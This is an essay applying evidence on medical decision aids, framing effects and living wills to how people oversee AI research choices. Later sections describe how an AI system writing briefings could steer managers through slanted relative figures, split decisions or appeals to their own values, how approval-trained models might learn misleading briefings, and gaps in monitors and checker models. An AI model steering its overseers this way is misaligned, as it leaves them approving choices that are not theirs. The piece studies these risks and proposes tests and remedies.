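Researchers usually measure knowledge with a short test on the condition and the options. To measure risk perception, they ask patients how likely an outcome is and count the answers close to the evidence. The 1.94 is a risk ratio, so if 30 of every 100 patients in usual care had an accurate idea of the risks, about 58 of every 100 with an aid would. Patients count as passive if they leave the decision to the clinician, and a ratio of 0.72 means 28% fewer did so with an aid.

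These results show fairly convincingly that decision aids inform people and lead more of them to take part in the decision. This is unsurprising, since some of the comparison patients received no information.

The trials found no difference in regret, which is harder to interpret. Stacey and colleagues treat regret as a possible harm, so for them the result is reassuring. But if aids saved many people from treatments they didn't want, we might expect those people to regret less. One explanation is that patients rarely regret a choice they didn't know they had. Susan, for example, regretted her mastectomy only after talking to her friend.

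Values-congruent choice is the most important outcome here because it is the reason for giving the decision to the patient. The estimate of 1.75 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 2.13, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Cochrane attributes the lower certainty to the small number of trials behind the estimate, since only 21 of the 209 supplied usable results. If researchers tended to measure congruence where they expected an aid to improve it, or to publish it when it had improved, the true effect is smaller than the estimate. Stacey and colleagues couldn't tell whether outcomes had been reported selectively in 100 of the trials.

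### Measuring whether a choice fits someone's values

Reder and Kolip (2017), in *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, drew a sample of 7,400 German women aged 50 and randomly assigned them to a decision aid or the screening programme's standard brochure. They measured informed choice in a common way, by combining a woman's knowledge, her attitude to screening, and whether she intended to attend or did attend. On this kind of measure, a woman who knows enough and dislikes the idea of screening makes an informed choice if she doesn't attend.

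A measure that combines knowledge and matching can rise when only knowledge has improved. Suppose that 80 of every 100 women act in line with their attitude, with or without an aid, and that an aid raises the share who know enough from 40% to 70%. If the women who know enough are no more consistent than the others, the number making informed choices that match their attitude rises from 32 to 56 in every 100, even though the total acting in line with their attitude is still 80. The ratio, 1.75, is the same as in the Cochrane review.

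This example is invented, and the trials in the review may not have worked this way. Patients with aids also reported being 7.86 points less undecided about their own values, which suggests that aids do more than teach facts. But we can't tell from a single pooled ratio how much of the improvement was in matching.

A woman's attitude to having a mammogram is also very close to her choice about whether to have one. She could favour screening and attend, and so count as consistent, without having considered how much she would mind a false alarm. Researchers could measure consistency better by asking women about each outcome separately, some time before the choice, and then checking which option best fits their answers.

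### Trials in which patients chose differently

Another approach is to compare what informed and uninformed patients choose. If their choices differ, at least some of the uninformed patients were probably getting something they wouldn't have wanted had they been informed.

*Effects of decision aids for menorrhagia on treatment choices, health outcomes* (Kennedy, Sculpher and Coulter, 2002) reports a trial of 894 women with heavy menstrual bleeding, split into three groups. One group got ordinary care. The second got a booklet and video six weeks before seeing a specialist, and the third got the same pack and an interview with a research nurse just before the appointment. According to The Independent's *Counselling reduces rate of surgery for women*, the interview covered questions such as whether a woman wanted to keep her womb, how she felt about taking drugs long term, and how she would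 cope with three months of recovery after a hysterectomy.

Over two years, 48% of the women in ordinary care had a hysterectomy, as did 48% of those who received only the pack and 38% of those who received the pack and the interview. The lead researcher told HealthDay that women seemed to need the structure of an interview before they could use the information to reach a firm decision.

In the full report of the trial, *A multicentre randomised controlled trial assessing the costs and benefits* (2003), women who had only the pack were more likely than those in ordinary care to have a treatment preference after seeing the specialist, but they didn't end up with different treatment. Women who had the interview were less likely to want either a hysterectomy or drugs, so they weren't simply choosing drugs over surgery. In the long run, they also rated the results of their treatment more highly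 than women in ordinary care did.

This is good evidence that an interview can change what happens to patients, and the higher ratings suggest that the change suited them. It is weaker evidence that the interview worked by clarifying their values, because the other women had no equivalent conversation with a nurse. An hour with a sympathetic listener might raise satisfaction whatever they talked about.

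*Randomized, Controlled Trial of an Interactive Videodisc Decision Aid* (Morgan, Deber and colleagues, 2000) tested an interactive video for patients with heart disease in Toronto. Mulley and colleagues report that 58% of those who used it preferred bypass surgery or having an artery opened, compared with 75% of those who didn't. They attribute the difference to a false belief that these procedures prevent heart attacks. That may be right, but the definitive evidence they cite against the belief came out in 2007, seven years after the trial. If they are right, the video mostly corrected a factual mistake rather than helping patients work out what they value.

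In a trial by Deyo and colleagues, which Mulley and colleagues also describe, decision aids moved patients' choices in the direction we would expect from the evidence, rather than merely frightening people away from surgery. Among patients with a herniated disc, who tend to recover eventually without an operation, the share choosing surgery fell from 47% to 32%. Among patients with spinal stenosis (a narrowing of the spinal canal), who tend not to recover without one, it rose from 29% to 39%.

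### The claim that 40% fewer men want prostate surgery

*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* also claims that 40% fewer men prefer surgery for an enlarged prostate once they know about the risk of sexual problems. It lists this figure beside the results from Toronto and from the trial on menstrual bleeding, without indicating that it comes from a different kind of study. In the longer report on which the article is based, Mulley and colleagues attribute the figure to "an observational study" by Wagner.

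That study is *The Effect of a Shared Decisionmaking Program on Rates of Surgery* (Wagner, Barrett and colleagues, 1995). Two groups of urologists piloted an interactive video for men choosing between surgery and watchful waiting. The researchers looked at the men's preferences and compared surgery trends in the pilot regions with those in other regions of the same two health organisations.

The comparison regions make this better evidence than a before-and-after count. But nobody assigned the regions at random, and urologists who agree to pilot such a programme may already have been losing enthusiasm for surgery. The number of operations also depends on what doctors recommend, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean that men's preferences changed.

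Later trials haven't confirmed the 40% reduction in surgery, so it is best treated as a promising result from a pilot. In a footnote, Mulley and colleagues mention a randomised trial that found the same reduction and a British trial in which more men chose surgery, but both were too small to be reliable. *Decision Aids for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia and Prostate Cancer* (2015) cites a 1992 study in which men who got an aid knew more and were more satisfied, but were no less likely to choose surgery.

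### Health outcomes and everyday use

Decision aids don't seem to make people healthier. In Kennedy and colleagues' trial, neither the pack nor the interview had a consistent effect on women's general health, and Stacey and colleagues call for more research on whether patients stick to the treatment they choose. But when two options are both medically acceptable, an aid may help a patient switch to the one she prefers without raising her score on a health questionnaire, because the questionnaire doesn't measure what she was trading off.

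Poor uptake is a bigger problem. According to Cochrane's 2024 news item on the review, more than 90 clinical guidelines have referred to it, but health systems still find aids hard to put into practice. Group Health, which had over 600,000 members in Washington state, made an unusually determined attempt. Fierce Healthcare reports that Group Health's leaders considered routine use of the aids mandatory for joint replacement. *Surgeons decrease joint replacement rates, costs* reports that clinic staff had to watch the aids themselves and that each clinic got its own plan for using them.

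The 2015 article on prostate aids covers Group Health's first 18 months with the aids. Urologists were supposed to order one for every man with an enlarged prostate or localised prostate cancer, but only about a quarter of the men with an enlarged prostate and 56% of those with cancer received one. In earlier interviews, some urologists had doubted that the aids were accurate. Doctors elsewhere often say that they already share decisions well, that they lack the time, or that patients can't cope with the information. However, aids used during a consultation add only about a minute and a half.

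Surgery fell by 32% among men who had already tried drugs for an enlarged prostate. Yet men in this group who received a decision aid were 2.8 times as likely to have surgery as those who didn't. The researchers think urologists were ordering aids mainly for men they already expected to operate on. They credit the fall to the whole programme, in which urologists attended meetings and reviewed monthly figures on how much surgery they did, rather than to any direct effect of the aids on patients.

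This explanation is plausible, but it makes the fall in surgery less reassuring. Doctors who see monthly surgery figures may operate less regardless of what their patients want. The researchers had no data on the men's later quality of life, so they couldn't tell whether the men who avoided surgery were better off.

### Aids run by language models

If patients need an interview as well as a leaflet, cost is likely to be an obstacle, but a language model might conduct the interview cheaply. There is still very little evidence for this. In *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) built a website for people in Taiwan deciding in advance which life-sustaining treatments they would want.

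The researchers began by watching hospital teams discuss treatment choices with patients. A social worker told them about a patient who said nothing throughout the consultation and chose every treatment. The family was shocked and kept asking questions afterwards, until it emerged that the patient wanted to die with dignity and had to sign a new decision. Existing websites ask about values in a text box but don't use the answer, so they wouldn't have caught the mismatch between the patient's choice and wishes.

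PreCare has three AI assistants. The first interviews users about their values and asks follow-up questions. The second answers users' questions using a collection of facts that three doctors have checked. The third goes through the consequences of each option with the user, including its cost and the work it would mean for relatives.

Twelve people compared the site with and without the assistants, and 92% preferred it with them. They also learned more, explored their values further and felt more confident in their decisions. With only 12 users, the comparison shows little more than that people will accept such an aid. The reported results don't include whether the decisions matched the users' values, and greater confidence doesn't show that they did, because a chatbot that agreed with everything people said could also make them confident.

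Researchers testing conventional aids can face the opposite difficulty of patients who are already confident. *Piloting of a Decision Aid for Recurrent Tonsillitis* compared an aid with usual care in 38 patients and found no significant difference in how they rated the quality of their decision. The aid group started with a score of 3.93 out of 4 on a four-question checklist much like NHS England's, so even a very useful aid couldn't have raised it much.

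### An aid for a company's board

Suppose the board of an AI company has to choose between recipes A and B. An aid modelled on NHS England's leaflet would state the decision, who it affects and when the board must make it. It would list four options, which are recipe A, recipe B, keeping the present model and waiting for a larger test. For each recipe it would give the number of harmful answers and wrongful refusals per 10,000 queries, with a few real examples of both. It would also mark which figures came from tests and which from somebody's judgement.

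Each board member would then say privately, before hearing the others' views, whether one harmful answer is worse than 30 wrongful refusals. Given the results of Kennedy and colleagues' trial, somebody should also interview each member about their reasons. In the meeting, team talk would mean explaining what the tests have settled and what they can't.

The gains in knowledge and risk perception seem the most likely to transfer, since aids have produced them across 71 very different decisions. They would probably be smaller, because board members usually start with more information than a patient who was given none. They also depend on reliable estimates of the risks. If nobody knows how likely a model is to be scheming, an aid that gives a probability may only make the board more confident in a bad number.

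Aids might also make board members less passive, which would be valuable if they had got used to approving whatever the AI system recommended. The evidence on values-congruent choice is the least likely to apply to boards, because a patient usually chooses for herself among known options, while a board chooses for millions of users, sometimes among options that nobody has tried. The Cochrane review included people making decisions for a family member, but its main results don't separate them from people choosing for themselves. A board's members may also disagree, in which case its decision has no single set of values to match.

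### A trial with boards

A trial could test this directly. Researchers would recruit panels of five people who approve model releases, or plausibly could, and give them real training choices with measured effects. They would randomly assign each panel to receive an ordinary research summary, an aid, or an aid and individual interviews, as Kennedy and colleagues did with their patients. To keep the comparison fair, members of panels without interviews would spend the same time talking to someone about an unrelated subject.

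Several weeks earlier, the researchers would estimate each member's threshold weights from simple comparisons between outcomes, without mentioning the recipes. They would ask a large sample of users to make the same comparisons. The main outcome would be how often a panel chose the option that most of its members' earlier answers favoured. A second outcome would be how often the panel chose the option that most users' answers favoured, since an aid could help a panel follow its own values while ignoring everyone else's.

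To have a good chance of detecting a rise in matching from 50% to 65%, researchers would need about 170 choices in each of the three groups. They would need more if each panel made several choices, because choices by the same people tend to be alike. They should report knowledge and matching separately, so that readers don't mistake a rise in one for a rise in the other.

Some of the choices should include an option that is better on every count, to check that panels can recognise one. Others should have too little evidence for a confident choice, and the researchers would record whether the panel asked for more tests. For this first trial, people with no stake in the recipes should write the aids and conduct the interviews. Testing an aid written by the system that developed the recipes would be a separate trial.

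## How far advisers steer the choices they inform

An AI system that has developed two training recipes will probably also write the briefing on them, because it knows the results best. It could then settle the choice without stating anything false. It could tell managers that recipe A cuts harmful answers by 60% compared with recipe B (from 10 to 4 per 10,000 queries) and raises wrongful refusals by only 1.8 percentage points. Or it could tell them that recipe B cuts wrongful refusals by 60% compared with recipe A (from 300 to 120 per 10,000) and raises harmful answers by only 0.06 points. If managers would choose A after reading the first briefing and B after reading the second, they are approving a choice that the briefing's writer has already made.

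### The same results as survival or as deaths

Stephen Pauker, who helped devise the treatment threshold, later co-wrote a well-known study of this problem. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many of every 100 patients were still alive at each stage, and others read how many had died.

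| Of every 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 alive, 10 dead | 100 alive, 0 dead |
| After one year | 68 alive, 32 dead | 77 alive, 23 dead |
| After five years | 34 alive, 66 dead | 22 alive, 78 dead |

Radiation is safer at first, but more people are alive five years after surgery. The choice reasonably depends on how someone weighs the near future against the distant one, but not on whether the results are given as survival or deaths. Yet Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% of those who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. They suggest that a fall in deaths from 10 to 0 looks more important than a rise in survivors from 90 to 100. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to this effect than patients. *Puzzle*, a teaching exercise on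 statistics.com, reports that 84% of the physicians, whom it calls surgeons, chose surgery when they read about survival and 50% when they read about deaths.

If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 of every 100 people would have chosen differently after reading the other version. The exact figure is uncertain, because Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, give the original result as 75% choosing surgery in one version and 58% in the other, a gap of 17 points. Tversky and Kahneman's figures cover only 583 of the 1,153 participants, which may explain the discrepancy.

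McNeil and colleagues also found that people chose surgery more often when the form named the treatments than when it left them unidentified. Calling recipe A "the safety-tuned model" in a briefing might similarly increase support for it.

Macchi and Zulato suspected that many people had misread the death figures. These are running totals, so the 32 deaths in the first year include the 10 from the operation. Someone who adds 10, 32 and 66 gets 108 deaths among 100 patients. In one of their experiments with students in Milan, 64% of those who read the original survival figures chose surgery, compared with 22% of those who read the original death figures. Other students read that 10 patients die during treatment, 22 more within a year and 34 more within five years. Of these, 71% chose surgery, compared with 73% of those who read a similarly clarified survival version.

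A further experiment with 430 people supports this explanation. About half of those who read running totals of deaths said the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of those who read separate counts. This is encouraging for people who write briefings, because a confusing table is easier to fix than a bias in how people think about death. But only 45 students read each clarified version in the Milan experiment, so the results can't rule out a remaining gap of about 20 points.

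An adviser can also steer people by splitting up a decision. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Asked to make two choices, 73% of people took the certain gain and the risky loss, which combined give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, although it is plainly better, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When people saw the combined outcomes before choosing, everyone chose the better pair. An AI system that refers choices one at a time could similarly lead managers into a combination they would reject if they saw it as a whole.

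### When the adviser recommends an option

A recommendation can outweigh a patient's preferences even if the doctor presents the figures fairly. Scherr and colleagues (2017), in *Physician recommendations trump patient preferences*, followed 257 men with localised prostate cancer at four US veterans' hospitals. Before each man saw a urologist, they asked him which treatment he was leaning towards, how anxious the cancer made him and how interested he was in sex. They then recorded whether he had active treatment or monitoring.

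The urologist's recommendation was the main predictor of which treatment each man received. Recommendations depended heavily on the patient's age and how aggressive his tumour looked, but Scherr and colleagues found no connection between recommendations and patients' preferences. Urologists discussed patients' interest in sex in fewer than 15% of appointments, although treatment can affect it.

The recommendations were not randomized, so this is weaker evidence than the lung cancer experiment. A man with a worrying tumour might have chosen active treatment whatever his urologist said. Most of the urologists were also still in training. The test for a link between preferences and recommendations gave a statistic of 0, when unrelated preferences would usually give about 6 by chance, so the statistical model may not have fitted properly.

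The finding that the urologists rarely asked about sex doesn't depend on that model, and it may be the most useful one for AI research. An AI system should ask managers how they weigh harmful answers against refusals before it recommends a recipe. If it recommends one first, their answers may just repeat its advice.

### AI systems told to persuade

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI systems can move people's views when trying to persuade them. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.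 The table shows how far each human group moved people's ratings compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
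| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6p, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive because they wrote more and replied faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A word limit would therefore make an AI adviser less persuasive, though perhaps still as persuasive as a champion debater.

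The researchers told the AI systems in these conversations to argue for one side, whereas managers being briefed on a research choice would ask for a balanced account. Managers also know more about training methods than most people know about a given policy. Knowledge may offer only limited protection against persuasion, since the AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 among those who knew less.

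When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. This fading matters little if managers approve a model the day they read the briefing. The study is best read as a measure of how far an AI adviser could steer people if it argued for a particular answer. It doesn't measure how far a system meant to be fair would steer them by accident.

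### Advisers who argue from people's own values

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested which AI advisers people would rather ask. The 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a work presentation.

Three advisers replied to each dilemma. For a participant who cared more about other people than about achievement, the replies to the birthday dilemma were:

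- go, because being there shows your friend that you care (her decision and her reasons)
- go, because it will strengthen your reputation (her decision but not her reasons)
- stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself (her reasons but not her decision)

Participants chose the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. The preference is modest, since random choices would give each adviser about 33%. It disappeared when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks. Participants turned down all three in 12% of cases when they wanted advice, and in 38% when the adviser would act for them.

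Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the adviser that supposedly disagreed with them. They measured whom people would ask for advice but did not measure whether the advice changed anyone's decision.

The result still gives some reason to hope that managers would welcome an AI adviser that challenges them, but it also suggests how such an adviser could steer them. Suppose the managers worry most about wrongful refusals, and the adviser favours recipe A. It could argue that one widely reported harmful answer would force the company to make its next model far more cautious, so A would lead to fewer refusals in the long run. That argument might be right, and a deliberative adviser might make it openly. But managers may not check an argument very carefully when it appeals to their own concerns.

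### Briefings that win approval

Bowkis and colleagues' worry about training on human approval applies to briefings as well as research. If managers more readily approve briefings that sound confident and leave out awkward details, a system trained on their reactions could learn to write briefings that way.

The persuasion experiments show that people's ratings of an adviser can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people thought it had lied. People's sense of having learned a lot was also as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. A company that rewarded a model for making readers feel well informed could therefore end up rewarding false claims about as much as true ones.

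Park and colleagues cite a finding by Bansal and colleagues that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it was correct. They also cite evidence that people examine an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues point to models that write convincing but false mathematical proofs or oversell unfinished work.

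This evidence is indirect, because none of it compares briefings from the same model before and after training on approval. A company could do this by giving each version's briefings to a different group of managers. It could then test how well the managers understood the options and count how many accepted the recommendation. If training raised acceptance but not understanding, it would have made the briefings more persuasive but no more informative.

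### Remedies

Showing people both the survival and the mortality figures may not be enough to stop the wording from steering their choice. In a 1990 experiment, patients who saw the lung cancer results both ways, for three points in time, chose as if they had seen only the deaths. When the researchers gave figures for six points in time, patients and physicians both preferred the option that people usually choose after seeing only survival. The amount of detail apparently mattered as well as the wording. Macchi and Zulato's explanation may apply here too, since people can misread a running total of deaths even with the number of survivors printed beside it.

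Absolute numbers would probably help more with recipes A and B. Doctors tend to be keener on a treatment when its benefit is given as a relative reduction, and both slanted briefings used a relative reduction for the effect they were meant to emphasise. A table of harmful answers and refusals per 10,000 queries would make that kind of slanting harder. Macchi and Zulato's separate counts are an example of clearer numbers that has been tested, though on a small scale.

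Under international standards for decision aids, developers should present the good and bad features of each option in equal detail. An AI company could easily adopt the same rule. But the trials in the Cochrane review compared aids with usual care, not balanced aids with slanted ones, so they don't show how well the rule prevents steering. Disclosure looks less promising, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

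Patients can also get a second opinion, and a company could ask another AI system to check a briefing or write a separate one. Suppose each system overlooks the slant in 20% of slanted briefings. Both will overlook it 4% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% of the time if they have identical blind spots, in which case the extra check achieves nothing. Systems trained in similar ways are likely to be closer to having identical blind spots.

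Models from different companies may share fewer faults. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones, so models don't all have the same faults. But when Park and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to identify the conflicting values in 200 dilemmas, they agreed on the main conflict in 172. Both models may have been right, or they may have learned the same habits from similar data.

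A company could measure the overlap by deliberately slanting some briefings and counting how often both systems miss the slant. Until it does, a person should write the second briefing for the most important choices, especially those about the system's own successor.

### Randomising the briefing

An experiment could measure how much the wording of a briefing affects research choices. For each of several real choices between training methods, researchers would write two accurate briefings, one slanted towards option A and the other towards option B, and randomly assign each participant one to read. If 65% chose A after one briefing and 40% after the other, the wording would have determined the choice of at least 25 people in every 100. With about 390 people reading each version, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a gap of 10 points. Few AI companies have that many people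 who approve training methods, so most participants would have to be other people with technical training.

Some participants would face the same choice again a few weeks later, half with the same briefing and half with the opposite one. The group that rereads the same briefing would show how often people change their minds for no obvious reason. If 10% of that group switched and 30% of the other group did, the wording would account for about 20 percentage points. Other groups could test the remedies, including a plain table of counts and second briefings from the same model, another company's model or a person.

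Deliberately slanted briefings show only how far people could be led. To learn how far people usually are led, the researchers should have another group read whatever the AI system writes when asked only to inform, and compare that group's choices with those of people who read the plain table. If the two groups choose alike and understand the options equally well, managers can reasonably let the system write their briefings. If the groups' choices differ as much as those of the readers in the lung cancer experiment did, a manager's approval is poor evidence that the decision was her own.

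## How many decisions people can take, and what they can settle in advance

Even a system that refers the right choices and describes them fairly can refer too many. People who receive more choices than they have time for will leave some waiting and approve others without much thought. Medicine has long had this problem, and some of its solutions have worked better than others.

### What an extra minute and a half costs

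A decision aid seems to add little time to a consultation. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* reports that aids used during the consultation added an average of 1.5 minutes across eight trials with 2,702 participants. The true average is probably between 0.8 and 2.2 minutes. Aids that patients used beforehand made no detectable difference, but that result comes from only five trials with 420 participants and is compatible with anything from a saving of nearly eight minutes to an extra two. Neither figure includes the time patients spend on the aid at home.

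Doctors have little time to spare. Porter and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care*, simulated a list of 2,500 patients typical of American adults and calculated that one primary care doctor would need 26.7 hours a day to give them all the care that guidelines recommended in 2020. Healthcare Innovation's *Study: PCPs Need 26.7 Hours Per Day to Provide Recommended Care* breaks this down into 14.1 hours for prevention, 7.2 for chronic disease, 2.2 for acute illness and 3.2 for records and messages.

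The exact total is uncertain because, as I.M. Matters' *Not enough time for primary care clinicians to provide guideline-recommended care* (2022) notes, there was little evidence on how long each chronic disease takes at each visit. But a doctor with only 1,500 patients would still need 16 hours a day, so the estimate could be much too high and the work still wouldn't fit into a working day.

The overload comes from many recommendations added together. A doctor who spends an extra minute and a half with each of 2,500 patients once a year needs 62.5 more hours, or about 17 minutes per working day. Most people would think a better decision is worth that time. Ten such additions take nearly three hours a day, but anyone who considers them one at a time could reasonably approve all ten.

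Porter and colleagues propose that doctors share the work with other staff. Dietitians, for example, would advise patients with diabetes. UChicago News reports that other staff could handle 65% of primary care services. That would cut the doctor's day to 9.3 hours, which is long but possible.

### The volume of AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research is done by AI systems and how well people oversee them. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person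 supervised.

The 26% is a rough figure. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how much of each kind of task AI did, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

Suppose each of the 30,000 agents refers one choice a day, and each choice takes a person ten minutes. The company would need 5,000 hours of human attention every day, or 625 people working eight hours each on nothing else. If each agent referred one choice a month, about 21 people could keep up. Whether people can cope therefore depends heavily on how often agents refer choices, and Anthropic's published figures don't include that.

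Mint reports how often possible misbehaviour reaches a person. In August, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these go to people. At ten minutes each, one person could read all 50 in a long day. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so they would probably not flag an agent that chose recipe B over recipe A without telling anyone.

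Later figures suggest that staff are already short of attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August employees' agents worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that the share of these sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

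Press reports differ on how long agents wait for people. Business Today reports that agents spend about 80% of session time waiting, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, attributes 80% of session delays to waiting for human input. The second claim could be true even if agents hardly ever waited. Either way, a wait does little harm if the agent has other work to do.

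The workload is also growing quickly. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* cites a company filing in which the value of internal Claude use, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, doubling roughly every month. Some of the rise may reflect more expensive models rather than more work, but no company can double its number of reviewers every month. If the number of choices grew at anything like that rate, agents would have to refer a shrinking share of them to people.

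Delays become serious well before reviewers are fully occupied. Suppose choices reach one reviewer at random and take ten minutes each to review, on average. Under the standard formula for a single queue, a choice waits an average of 10 minutes if she is busy half the time, 90 minutes if she is busy 90% of the time, and more than three hours at 95%. A company that wants prompt answers therefore has to leave its reviewers some spare time. Otherwise, they will be tempted to approve choices just to clear the queue.

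### Deciding once for many cases

Doctors can usually operate without consent on an unconscious patient who will die without the operation, because nearly everyone would want them to. They can't give a treatment they know the patient has refused, such as a transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness who carries a card refusing blood. Similarly, an AI agent that finds its training run is leaking private data should stop the run and tell people afterwards. It should still ask before acting to meet a launch deadline, because its managers are able to answer.

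A *standing order* lets a nurse give a flu vaccine to any patient who meets written criteria without asking a doctor each time. Standing orders suit effective care. In Anthropic's August study, the rule against methods that clearly damaged a model's other abilities worked much the same way.

Managers could also use standing orders to settle some trade-offs. If the managers' weights all lay between 40 and 80 refusals per harmful answer, the system could make any choice with a threshold weight outside that range and refer the rest. If 15% of choices fell inside the range, the 5,000 hours a day would drop to 750.

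A *default* is what happens if nobody chooses. For example, hospital staff normally try to restart a patient's heart unless her record contains an order not to. Defaults take no time, but whoever sets one decides for everyone who never thinks about it. A sensible default for an AI company is the option that is easiest to reverse, such as keeping the present model until someone approves a new one.

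### Why living wills disappointed

An *advance directive* records a patient's wishes in case she later can't express them. One kind, the *living will*, lists treatments she would accept or refuse. Another, the *durable power of attorney*, names somebody to decide for her. Living wills seem ideal for saving time, because the patient thinks about the decision once, calmly, and the doctors only have to read the answer.

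In *Enough*, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) review the research and conclude that living wills have failed as public policy. They argue that living wills can work only if five conditions hold.

| Condition | Evidence cited by Fagerlin and Schneider |
|---|---|
| People write one | About 18% of Americans had, and 35% of dialysis patients in one study, although all of those patients thought it a good idea |
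| They know what they will want | Almost a third of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed, over periods as short as two years |
| They can say it clearly | When Schneider asked people what their living will said, the usual answer was that they didn't want to be "a vegetable" |
| It reaches those who decide | Only 16% of the hospital charts of 182 patients with living wills contained the document |
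| Those people understand and follow it | In a randomised trial, relatives who read the patient's living will predicted her wishes no better than relatives who hadn't, at about 70% |

The third condition was especially hard to meet. Early living wills stated wishes too general to settle anything. Their supporters then wrote detailed questionnaires, which asked patients about more situations than they could understand. The "values history" came next. It was a long statement of the patient's beliefs, from which doctors were supposed to infer what she would want. Fagerlin and Schneider think each change improved the documents in one respect but made them worse in another.

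Better communication didn't solve the problem either. SUPPORT, an American trial reported in 1995, involved about 4,800 seriously ill hospital patients. In one group, trained nurses asked patients about their wishes and passed the answers to their doctors, who also received forecasts of how long each patient was likely to live. Fagerlin and Schneider write that this enormous effort made "dismayingly little difference", although satisfaction with decisions improved. They also cite a finding that 78% of SUPPORT patients would rather leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor than have their own preferences followed.

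Joan Teno and colleagues studied why advance directives had so little effect. They found that the documents were often too vague to apply, and that relatives were absent or too distressed to press the patient's case. Doctors and families also didn't think a directive applied until the patient was "absolutely, hopelessly ill", and by then further treatment looked pointless regardless of the directive. The researchers found no sign that doctors were simply overruling directives.

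Fagerlin and Schneider argue against living wills, but some of their evidence is less damning than they suggest. In one study, a quarter of patients received care that conflicted with their living wills. The other three-quarters presumably did not, though many of them might have received the same care without a living will. Emergency doctors predicted the wishes of patients they had never met more accurately when they had the patients' living wills. Fagerlin and Schneider would themselves consider recommending a living will to a patient who has strong, specific preferences and is likely to face a crisis soon. Written instructions seem to help most when the writer can anticipate the decision and the reader knows nothing else about the writer.

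For most other patients who want some control, they recommend the durable power of attorney. The patient makes one fairly familiar choice, whom to trust, and the person she names will know far more about the situation when a decision is needed than she can know in advance.

### Constitutions and specifications

AI developers also write down in advance how their models should handle questions of value. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, but mostly explains the company's values and leaves Claude to apply them. It says that stopping to wait for people during a long task can waste time, and that Claude should look for ways to avoid this, for example by asking a question and continuing with other work, or by making choices that people can easily see and undo. Claude should be much more cautious before a destructive action,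 because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

Under the late-2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, a model and its user should agree on a "scope of autonomy" before a complex or risky task. The scope covers which subgoals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. The permission expires at a set point unless a person renews it. This is like a medical standing order with an expiry date, which is a good way to deal with preferences that change.

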